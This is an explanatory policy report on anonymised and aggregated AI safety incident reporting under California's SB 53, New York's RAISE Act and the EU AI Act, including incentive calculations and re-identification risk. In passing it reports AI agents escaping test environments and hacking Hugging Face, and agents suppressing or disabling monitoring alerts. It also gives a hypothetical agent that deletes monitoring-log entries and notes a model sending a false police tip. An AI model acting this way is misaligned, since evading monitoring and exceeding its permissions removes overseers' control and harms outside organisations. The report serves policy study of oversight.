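# Anonymised and Aggregated Reporting of AI Safety Incidents, and Whether It Encourages Companies to Disclose Problems

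## What anonymised reporting is and why a company might stay silent

In anonymised reporting of AI safety incidents, a company tells a government office or another trusted body about something that went wrong with an AI system, and the recipient shares what it learned without naming the company. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident broadly, as an event in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. A near miss is an incident that could have caused harm but did not. The paper's example is a political deepfake that a model produces and social media platforms remove before it spreads. Laws often use narrower definitions. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", a category that mainly covers harm that has already happened and excludes near misses.

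Supporters of anonymised reporting hope that companies will tell governments more if they have less to fear from publicity. This matters most where companies can lawfully stay silent, as they often can in the United States. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer of September 2026, found no broad federal duty to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. That could change soon. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force, a task force President Trump set up on 4 October 2026, is considering mandatory incident reporting and has 120 days to make its recommendations.

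### What a report contains and who learns the name

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares incident report templates from the European Commission, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). All three cover when the incident happened, which system contributed to it, what caused it and what harm followed, but in different depth. The Commission asks for the product's EU database number, its serial or batch number and its software version. It initially asks only what went wrong and what the likely cause is, and leaves root causes to a final report. The OECD asks how autonomously the system was acting, whether several systems interacted, and whether human error, misuse or overreliance played a part. CSET asks for technical documentation and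 an estimate of whether the harm can be remedied.

Much of the information in an incident report would identify the company even with its name removed, since a serial number or a system's documentation points to a single product. Whoever anonymises the report therefore has to remove or blur much more than the name, including some details that an engineer at another company would have needed.

The term "anonymous" is ambiguous because it can describe either a report or the publication based on it. With an open report, everyone who sees the information knows who sent it. With a confidential report, the recipient knows the sender's identity but doesn't reveal it to others. With an anonymous report, not even the recipient knows who sent it. Wei and Heim use these three categories but include "de-identified" under "anonymous", which obscures the fact that an agency can receive a confidential report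 that names the company and publish a de-identified version.

Incident reports can be published in anonymised or aggregated form. Suppose Company A reports that on 3 May its coding agent got past a network filter during a test and copied files from a hospital's server. An anonymised notice would say that an AI agent under test at an unnamed developer had reached an outside organisation's server and copied files. An aggregated table would add one to the year's count of agents that left their test environments, say from six to seven. Readers could still learn something about network filters from the notice. They would learn almost nothing about them from the count, but they would also have far less information for working out which company was involved, which is known as re-identification. Counts are also ambiguous because, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, nobody has settled whether a recurring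 failure is one incident or many. A count of seven could therefore include seven different flaws or a single flaw that caused every case.

Anonymity can also protect the victim rather than the developer. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency* that the company lets organisations affected by its models decide whether it names them.

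In most schemes the government knows which company sent a report, and only outsiders do not. Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in American safety-critical industries and found that mandatory systems for companies are mostly open or confidential rather than anonymous. A practical reason is that an agency cannot ask follow-up questions of a sender it does not know, and has less basis for trusting the report. So a proposal for "anonymous" reporting by AI companies usually means confidential reports to the government and anonymised information for everyone else. This shields the company from newspapers, customers and rivals, but not from the agency that holds its report, unless the law adds that protection.

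### Learning from incidents and punishing them

Governments want the reports because developers hold most of the evidence. When OpenAI searched its records in 2026 for earlier incidents, it used AI to flag material in 50 petabytes of data for people to examine, The Straits Times reported. No outside body could have run that search. But developers do not see everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents, and they add that a developer's monitoring may never detect harm spread thinly across many users.

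The other reason is near misses, which outsiders seldom hear about because there is no victim to complain. Near misses appear to be far more common than harms. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody, 18% caused minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Another estimate they cite puts near misses at up to 300 times the number of harmful events. These figures come from medicine, and nobody knows whether AI systems fail in similar proportions, because AI has no widely adopted system for collecting near misses.

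A government can use the reports for learning, to prevent the same failure elsewhere, or for accountability, which means making the responsible company correct the fault or pay for it. These goals conflict because if an agency fines a company that volunteered a report, other companies will be less willing to report. Wei and Heim found that systems with both goals are rare, and they suggest that a government that wants both may need separate systems.

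They describe any reporting system along seven dimensions, one of which is its goal. The last column of the table applies their framework to anonymised and aggregated reporting of AI safety incidents.

| Dimension | Options in Wei and Heim | Confidential reports with anonymised publication |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning or accountability | Mostly learning |
| Who reports to whom | Users, victims, third parties, employees, companies, governments | Companies to a government agency or trusted body |
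| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | Mostly safety and security |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, hazardous situation, near miss, harm | Ideally near misses as well as harms |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Either |
| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing with trusted parties, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Sharing or disclosure without names |

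The dimensions depend on one another. An agency without regulatory powers cannot punish anyone, so it is well suited to running a reporting system meant for learning. This is partly why NASA runs the confidential reporting system for American aviation. A regulator that receives the same report can promise not to make the company's name public, but the company still has to consider what the regulator itself will do.

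Anonymised reporting gives up accountability that might make companies more careful. In one study that Wei and Heim cite, laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general cut consumers' complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because firms that expected to answer for a breach took more care. Anonymised publication also leaves customers and investors unable to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, accept that only a few people may see the full details of an incident, but want some disclosure in return, such as partial public release or regular reports on trends to oversight bodies. Aggregated figures partly serve that purpose by letting the public see that reports are arriving, but they do not show whether any particular company has fixed anything.

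### Four obstacles, and which of them anonymity removes

A developer may keep quiet about an incident because it would suffer the bad publicity while everyone else benefited from the disclosure, as Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) observed in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) called this a collective action problem, made worse by each developer's doubt that its competitors would share too. They suggested anonymous disclosure to a trusted third party as one possible solution.

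Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, worked this into a fuller proposal for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models. Some of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, so the list of obstacles comes partly from inside the industry. It has four entries:

- Trade secrets. A description of a new model, or a log of a real incident, may be useful to a competitor.
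- Reputation. News of an incident or a weakness can cost a developer business.
- Legal liability. A disclosure may expose the company to claims. A duty to disclose test results may also discourage some companies from testing rigorously in the first place.
- Rivals. A developer may refuse to expose itself without some assurance that its competitors will do the same.

The proposal has a separate remedy for each obstacle, and anonymity addresses only one of them. To protect trade secrets, developers would tell only the government how they build and deploy a model. Other developers would learn about the hazardous use but not about the model's architecture, training methods, computing power or data. To protect reputations, the scheme would remove the company's name from damaging reports before other developers and outside experts saw them. Government bodies that had shown they could keep the material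 secure would still receive the names. To address concerns about rivals, developers would commit jointly in advance to taking part, perhaps by paying a bond that would be returned in instalments as they participated in good faith. Only developers that contributed reports would receive any. To address liability, the proposal relies on legislation to create a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some penalty or lawsuit if it reports as the law requires.

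MITRE, an American not-for-profit, launched a similar but smaller scheme for security incidents in October 2024. An organisation that submits an incident gains access to anonymised data on other members' incidents. In IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative* (2024), MITRE's Christina Liaghati said that anonymising the data spares members worry about their reputations.

Anonymity helps most with reputation, provided readers can't work out which company is involved. Kolt and colleagues concede that a reader may sometimes recognise a developer from the evaluations it ran. Anonymity also partly reduces the disadvantage of reporting when competitors don't. If nobody sees names, an honest company does not look worse than a silent competitor, though it still does the work of reporting and takes a legal risk that the competitor avoids. Anonymity does little to protect trade secrets,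 since the secret is usually in the technical content.

Liability is probably the obstacle to disclosure that anonymity reduces least, because the original report stays on file even when the published version leaves out the company's name.

The agency and the company both have copies of the incident report, and a court may order either to produce it. A victim may also know whose system did the damage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, describes how companies conceal the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of negligence, as already happens in cyber insurance. Wei and Heim report that firms that fear litigation may keep fewer records in the first place. They also cite a survey in which 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from use in court.

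A safe harbour addresses this directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one in which a company that finds a violation through systematic auditing, discloses it promptly and corrects it can receive a lower penalty or immunity, except in certain serious or bad-faith cases. The company can be publicly named and still have this protection.

Most of the evidence on whether anonymity brings in more reports concerns individuals such as nurses, who fear reprisal from an employer. Some of them stay afraid even when the system is truly anonymous. Wei and Heim found little research on anonymity where companies have a duty to report. Of the 30 articles on AI incident reporting that they examined for design details, 21 did not discuss the reporter's anonymity.

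### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the pieces fit together. Suppose a company has discovered an incident and compares the expected cost of reporting it with the expected cost of hiding it. It reports if

rR + L < q(R + L + P)

Here r is the chance that the public identifies the company after it reports, R is the cost of public identification, and L is the legal cost of the incident. The chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway is q, and P is the extra penalty for having concealed it. All numbers below are invented. Unless a row shows a different value, R = 100, L = 20, P = 50 and q = 0.3.

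| Situation | Cost of reporting | Cost of silence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named (r = 1) | 120 | 51 | Silent |
| Perfectly hidden (r = 0) | 20 | 51 | Reports |
| Named, exposure likely (q = 0.8) | 120 | 136 | Reports |
| Named, heavy penalty for concealment (P = 300) | 120 | 126 | Reports |
| Named, safe harbour removes L for those who report | 100 | 51 | Silent |
| Perfectly hidden, high legal cost (L = 70) | 70 | 66 | Silent |

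Anonymity changes the company's decision in the second row, and it need not be perfect. The company keeps reporting until r passes 0.31, where the two costs are equal at 51. The company will also report under its own name if exposure is likely enough or the penalty for concealment is heavy enough. Where the legal cost is high, the company stays silent even with perfect anonymity.

Governments can influence q and P. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* proposes combining mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. Each additional witness makes concealment riskier. Companies can weigh a penalty only if it is definite. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the Super Intelligence Force declared in October 2026 that AI companies have no choice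 about reporting incidents, but it did not specify the penalty for reporting late.

The formula leaves out a good deal, and its most doubtful assumption is that r and q are unrelated. A victim or journalist who might uncover a concealed incident might just as easily uncover a reported one, so r is unlikely to be much lower than q. With r at 0.3, the company compares 50 for reporting with 51 for staying silent, and only just reports. If the published summary raises r to 0.32, it stays silent. However, the public may judge a company more kindly if it had already told the government, which would make R smaller for companies that report.

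The formula also has no term for rivals, for the staff time a report takes, or for any benefit from reporting. The Standard's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (2026) reported that OpenAI promised in September 2026 to publish incidents under its own name, including those that harmed nobody. A company might do this because it expects exposure anyway, or because it wants credibility with regulators and a say in the rules they write. The formula accounts only for the first reason.

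## California's yearly anonymised report and the laws that resemble it

California was the first American state to put confidential incident reporting for the most capable AI models into law. Under the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), developers must report certain serious events to the state, which must produce a yearly summary without company names. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025). The first summary is due on 1 January 2027.

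The duty applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Some parts of the Act apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous year.

### What a developer has to report

The Act's text, which the online archive AGORA reproduces in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

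- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), alters them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A frontier model uses deception against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

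The law defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also arise in one of three ways: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or it evades the control of its developer or user. An earlier version of the bill, which the California State Assembly analysed in mid-2025, set the threshold at more than 100 deaths.

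Most of these categories require somebody to have been hurt already. A developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident if nobody was injured. Only the deception category can cover a near miss, and it depends on a difficult judgement.

Suppose a developer discovers that a coding agent used by its own staff has been deleting entries from a monitoring log, though nobody has been hurt. The deletions probably count as deception if they hid what the agent was doing, but the company must also decide whether they show a materially increased risk of an event on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. One engineer might think that an agent able to hide its actions from monitoring plainly raises that risk, while another might answer that this agent only edits code and couldn't hurt anyone. The company makes the first decision itself.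 If it decides that the event doesn't qualify, Cal OES, the state emergency office that receives the reports, may never hear of it.

In a similar case, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, noted the disclosure in his complaint when he sued the company a month later, in November 2026, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report this problem depends on the same judgement.

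### Deadlines, the portal and the penalty

If the company in the example decides that its log-deleting agent qualifies, it must tell Cal OES within 15 days of discovery, which is by 16 March. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The Act allows the company to amend its report when it learns more, but does not require it.

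The 15 days run from discovery, so a company that monitors its models poorly gets more time than one that monitors them well. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model under test that sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The event was far too minor for SB 53, but had the Act covered it, the 15 days would have started in September rather than July.

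Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit reports confidentially. The Act requires the reporting mechanism to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. The European and OECD templates cover much more, including causes. Cal OES could add questions, but a company can meet the statutory minimum in a few sentences.

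Cal OES must review every critical safety incident report from a developer, and may choose to review reports from the public. The Act does not require Cal OES to investigate the incident, or the developer to explain how it will prevent another one.

A large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. Frontier developers below the threshold have the same duty to report but do not face this penalty.

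The chance of getting caught may therefore matter more than the size of the fine. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement has to rely on press reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's own suspicions.

The Act makes tips from employees more likely. A developer may not retaliate against staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the Act to the Attorney General. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous complaints and give the person who complained a monthly update. The Act defines critical safety incidents slightly more broadly for the staff it protects from retaliation than for companies, including incidents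 with models below the frontier threshold and theft of model weights that damages property without injuring anyone.

### Who can read the report

California's Public Records Act normally lets anyone request a state agency's documents. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports from it. It also exempts employees' reports and the summaries large developers send to Cal OES about the risks of using their models internally. A journalist therefore has no right under the Public Records Act to the report on the log-deleting agent.

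The Legislature had to give a reason for this exemption because the state constitution protects public access to official records. It said the reports may contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. It did not claim that secrecy would make companies more willing to report.

Cal OES or the Attorney General may send the report to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or any appropriate state agency without removing the company's name. They must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. But the Act requires Cal OES to restrict reports about internal use of frontier models to staff with a specific need to know.

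The Attorney General can hold and pass on incident reports, and he is also the official who sues developers. SB 53 contains no safe harbour for companies that report, and nothing in it stops him from using a company's report as evidence against that company.

### What the yearly report must contain and leave out

From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous report. Cal OES must leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety, or national security, and anything that federal or state law forbids it to reveal.

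The Act defines neither "anonymized" nor "aggregated", and it sets no minimum content for the report. Cal OES could comply by publishing a single number, or a breakdown by category with a paragraph on common causes. If it reported that several agents had permission to edit their own logs, other developers could fix the same problem. But Cal OES would have to consider whether that detail exposed a weakness an attacker could use, and whether it pointed to a particular company, since there are so few frontier developers.

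The report goes to the Legislature and the Governor. The state's register of agency reports, in an entry titled *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, lists it as due on 1 January every year from 2027 to 2038. The register showed no report filed as of August 2026. A May 2026 copy of Cal OES's portal page gave no count of incident reports received, so the yearly report may provide the first official count.

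From 1 January 2027, the Attorney General must also produce anonymised and aggregated information each year about the reports he has reviewed from employees. The same exclusions apply, and he must also protect the employees' confidentiality. Adding the two yearly reports together could count the same event twice. If a developer reports the log-deleting agent to Cal OES and one of its engineers reports it to the Attorney General, the event may appear in both, and without names nobody outside government could tell.

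Some incidents may be missing from both reports because of a provision meant to spare companies duplicate paperwork. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting rules, even though the federal standard need not involve a report to California. If several developers chose this route, Cal OES might have few incidents to review, and a low total in its yearly report would be misleading unless Cal OES explained the reason.

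### What anonymity can change when reporting is compulsory

The previous section's calculation assumed that a company could choose whether to report. SB 53 requires a company to report a critical safety incident, but anonymity can still affect how the company classifies an event, how candidly it describes the event, and whether it tells the state about events the law does not cover.

Companies probably have the most discretion in how they classify an incident. A company that would rather not report can conclude, perhaps honestly, that an incident did not materially increase catastrophic risk. If that conclusion is wrong, the company is penalised only if the Attorney General learns of the event, disagrees with the company's judgement and wins in court. If we assume, purely for illustration, a 30% chance of all that happening, the expected penalty is at most $300,000. A company deciding a borderline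 case might well fear headlines more than that sum. Keeping its name out of the yearly report reduces this fear, though not the fear of lawsuits, so it may lead companies to report some borderline incidents.

Getting companies to report candidly is harder. Hoefer points out that a good incident report describes what failed, when the company discovered it, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short, which is also what a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to know. A company's lawyers therefore have good reason to leave detail out of the "short and plain statement".

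Under the Act, a frontier developer may not materially misrepresent the catastrophic risks that its models pose, but a reasonable mistake made in good faith does not count. This rule would apply to a company that knowingly called a dangerous event harmless. It would be much harder to use against a report that was accurate but left out most of what the engineers had learned.

The Act encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving models below the frontier threshold. The records exemption probably covers these voluntary reports, because it applies to "a report of a critical safety incident" submitted under the same section. This is not certain, because the Act's definition of a critical safety incident refers only to frontier models.

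A company that volunteers a report of a near miss on a frontier model gets less protection than one that files a required report, even though near misses are what safety researchers most want to see reported. The Act neither requires nor encourages developers to report them. If a developer did so anyway, the report would not, on a plain reading, be a report of a critical safety incident, so the exemption would not apply. Other exemptions in the Public Records Act, such as those that protect trade secrets, might keep parts of it private, but the developer could not count on that when deciding whether to send it. The near miss would not have to appear in the yearly report either, because that covers only critical safety incidents.

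*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the AI governance think tank GovAI, recommends making the reporting of near misses mandatory. It also recommends piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. A pilot seems right, since California has not yet published anything that would show how candid its confidential reports are.

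### Where California got the design

The Act grew out of Newsom's 2024 veto of SB 1047, a stronger AI safety bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Newsom also announced a working group of experts to develop something more workable. The group's final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), took a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would manage the risks of their own models and disclose what they were doing, and outsiders would be able to check.

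One of the report's principles concerned "adverse event reporting", a term from medicine for reports of harm after a product is in use. The report proposed a hybrid system in which developers would have to report and users could choose to. SB 53 follows this closely by requiring developers to report to Cal OES and allowing the public to do so. In the law's findings, the Legislature also repeats the working group's argument that such systems let governments monitor the effects of AI after its release.

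But the Act left out much of the verification. The working group had concluded that the industry needs independent outside evaluations, which SB 53 does not require. A large developer must describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not provide for outside inspectors to look for incidents the company has missed or misclassified.

The recipient of the reports also changed while the bill was in the Legislature, from the Attorney General in the mid-2025 version to Cal OES by the time of a later California State Assembly analysis. Cal OES is a less threatening recipient than the state's chief law officer because it is an emergency office that cannot itself sue for penalties. The change fits Wei and Heim's advice to separate learning from accountability, but only partly, because the final Act still lets the Attorney General pass the reports on, which presumes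 that he can get them.

### The hacks that fell below the threshold

In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. California officials said this attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

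The definitions explain that conclusion. Nobody died or was injured, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control did not apply. The damage was far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk had materialised. The only remaining category was deception against the developer, and it was uncertain whether the incident met that category's test of a materially increased catastrophic risk. A frontier model can evidently escape its developer's control and attack another company without anyone being required to tell the state. Wiener, who also wrote SB 53, told Pho that the state should have adopted his original, stronger bill.

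The case also shows that SB 53's confidentiality gives a company little protection from the state. Bonta opened an investigation in September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that he subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October for more details of its model security. On 16 November he sued under older laws unrelated to incident reporting. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found.

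The complaint includes figures that bear on whether companies tell governments more than they tell the public. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the state alleges that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of lost control by the time of the suit but had told investigators of more than 80, about three times as many. No court has tested these figures, and they do not mean that 80 attacks succeeded.

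That fits the idea that companies are more open in private, but it is weak evidence for anonymised reporting because OpenAI was answering a law enforcement investigation, not filing reports under a promise of confidentiality. Different ways of counting could also explain part of the gap. Other developers may conclude from the suit that what they tell the state can end up in a complaint against them, and SB 53's exemption from records requests does not remove that worry.

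### The proposals to widen the law

Newsom responded to the hacks on 18 September 2026 with an executive order directing the state's Government Operations Agency to work with Cal OES and outside experts on changes to the law. The changes included a wider definition of critical safety incidents that would cover losses of control such as the Hugging Face attack, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). The agencies had until 16 November. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) noted that some of the measures under consideration had been in a bill Newsom vetoed two years earlier.

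The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated the day of that deadline, and Newsom released it two days later. The governor's accompanying press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), lists expanded incident reporting alongside state safety standards, independent testing and a power to order emergency shutdowns. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and that whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

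These proposals would change a company's incentives in different directions. Wider whistleblower protection would make concealment riskier. So would independent auditors, who would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report. An auditor working inside a company may see the log-deleting agent even if the company decides it doesn't qualify.

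The proposal's shutdown power, however, could discourage companies from disclosing problems. If officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of a model, they could halt it at once, and the developer would have to go to court to lift the order. A company writing an incident report would know that a frank description might help to shut down its most valuable product. Leaving its name out of a summary published months later would not reassure it. After a shutdown, Cal OES would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its safety guidance.

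A 48-hour deadline would also give the state earlier warnings but less complete explanations, because two days after discovering an incident, a developer may know what happened but not why. Amended reports are optional under the present Act, so the state might never get the full explanation. The EU handles this by asking for a final report later.

None of the recommendations that the Governor's office and CalMatters list would alter the anonymised yearly report, but a wider definition would change its contents a great deal. A summary restricted to mass casualties, injuries and a few cases of deception might be empty for years, while one that included every serious loss of control could have covered dozens of events in 2026.

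The recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly to write "full incident reporting" into law.

Outside experts had reached a compatible view a week earlier. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on how to put SB 53 into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more damaging as models improve, and they say that how officials sort incoming reports is among the choices that will shape the system for years. They see the Act's main purpose as producing evidence for later laws, which is hard to achieve with a reporting duty that did not cover the Hugging Face attack. One author has since joined Cal OES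 and another Anthropic, so both have a close interest in the outcome.

The federal government has described incidents much more broadly. In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" in this guidance is one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The guidance also defines near misses and sets up channels for sharing them with the three agencies. The log-deleting agent would probably qualify without any need to argue about 50 casualties. But because the guidance is voluntary, a developer can still choose not to report, so the promise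 of confidentiality could matter more than it does under a compulsory law.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Ziosi and colleagues say California's SB 53 inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois. CalMatters also describes the two states' laws as similar to California's. The Illinois law is SB 315.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office must also issue yearly reports. Developers may find the department more intimidating than California's emergency office because it routinely supervises and penalises companies.

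In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) responded to New York's rules by arguing that reporting should extend beyond the largest developers. They cite a University of Toronto experiment showing that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Frontier developers might not know about such a worm, so a law that collects reports only from them could miss it, however well it protected their names.

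The European Union's AI Act has separate incident-reporting rules for two groups of providers. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for these reports. Article 78 sets the confidentiality rules for both groups.

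| | California (SB 53) | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | The market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| How fast | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is imminent danger to life | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Under the Code, 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
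| Who may see it | Cal OES and the Attorney General, who may send it to the Legislature, the Governor, federal government and state agencies | Authorities applying the Act, under a duty of confidentiality | The same |
| What officials must publish | Yearly anonymised and aggregated information | No yearly summary of incidents | No yearly summary of incidents |

The Code's deadline for cybersecurity breaches applies to the copying of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt, whereas California's law covers such copying only if somebody is. Under the Code, a developer sends a first report by the deadline, updates it while the incident is unresolved, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. This lets a company give a warning before it has established the cause, but it also creates more written records for anyone who later sues.

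The EU's confidentiality rule, Article 78, requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests in whatever they receive. Unlike California's law, it does not set up a regular anonymised public report. European authorities may therefore learn a good deal about incidents while the public learns nothing from them, not even the total number. California's report would give the public less detail than a named report, but the law requires some information to be published every year.

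GovAI reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the Hugging Face attack, which California's officials said did not have to be reported to the state. But GovAI also found that the EU does not require independent investigations of such incidents, or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

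## Whether a company can stay hidden among a few

California's anonymised yearly report will draw on a handful of companies, so each will be much harder to hide than it would be among thousands.

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a rough estimate of five to eight companies under the law, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. It also says that no current model reaches the law's computing threshold. These statements can both be true only if those companies had already begun training larger models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published frontier safety policies. This is a looser measure, because a company can publish a policy without meeting California's thresholds.

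The group is small because frontier models are expensive to develop, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives as the reason a few large technology companies dominate the market. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI models, expects a fixed threshold to cover many models eventually. The group may therefore grow, although one company can train many of those models. The Legislature could also change the group by updating the law's definitions, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must advise it every year on whether to do so.

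New York General Business Law's *Large frontier developer disclosure* requires the state to publish a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the registration portal is already open, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York uses the same computing and revenue thresholds as California, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Outsiders should therefore be able to use New York's list to identify nearly every large developer that could appear in California's report.

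### Seven developers and twelve incidents

Suppose California has widened its definition of a critical safety incident, and seven developers, A to G, report 12 incidents in a year. The numbers are invented. Cal OES can see the whole table below and is deciding how much of the last column to publish.

| Type of incident | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception of the developer | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
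| Loss of control | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Theft of model weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| All incidents | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

Statistical offices face the same decision when they want to publish an industry's turnover without revealing any one firm's. sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a handbook chapter on protecting business statistics, sets out the rules they commonly use to decide whether a figure, or "cell", is safe to publish.

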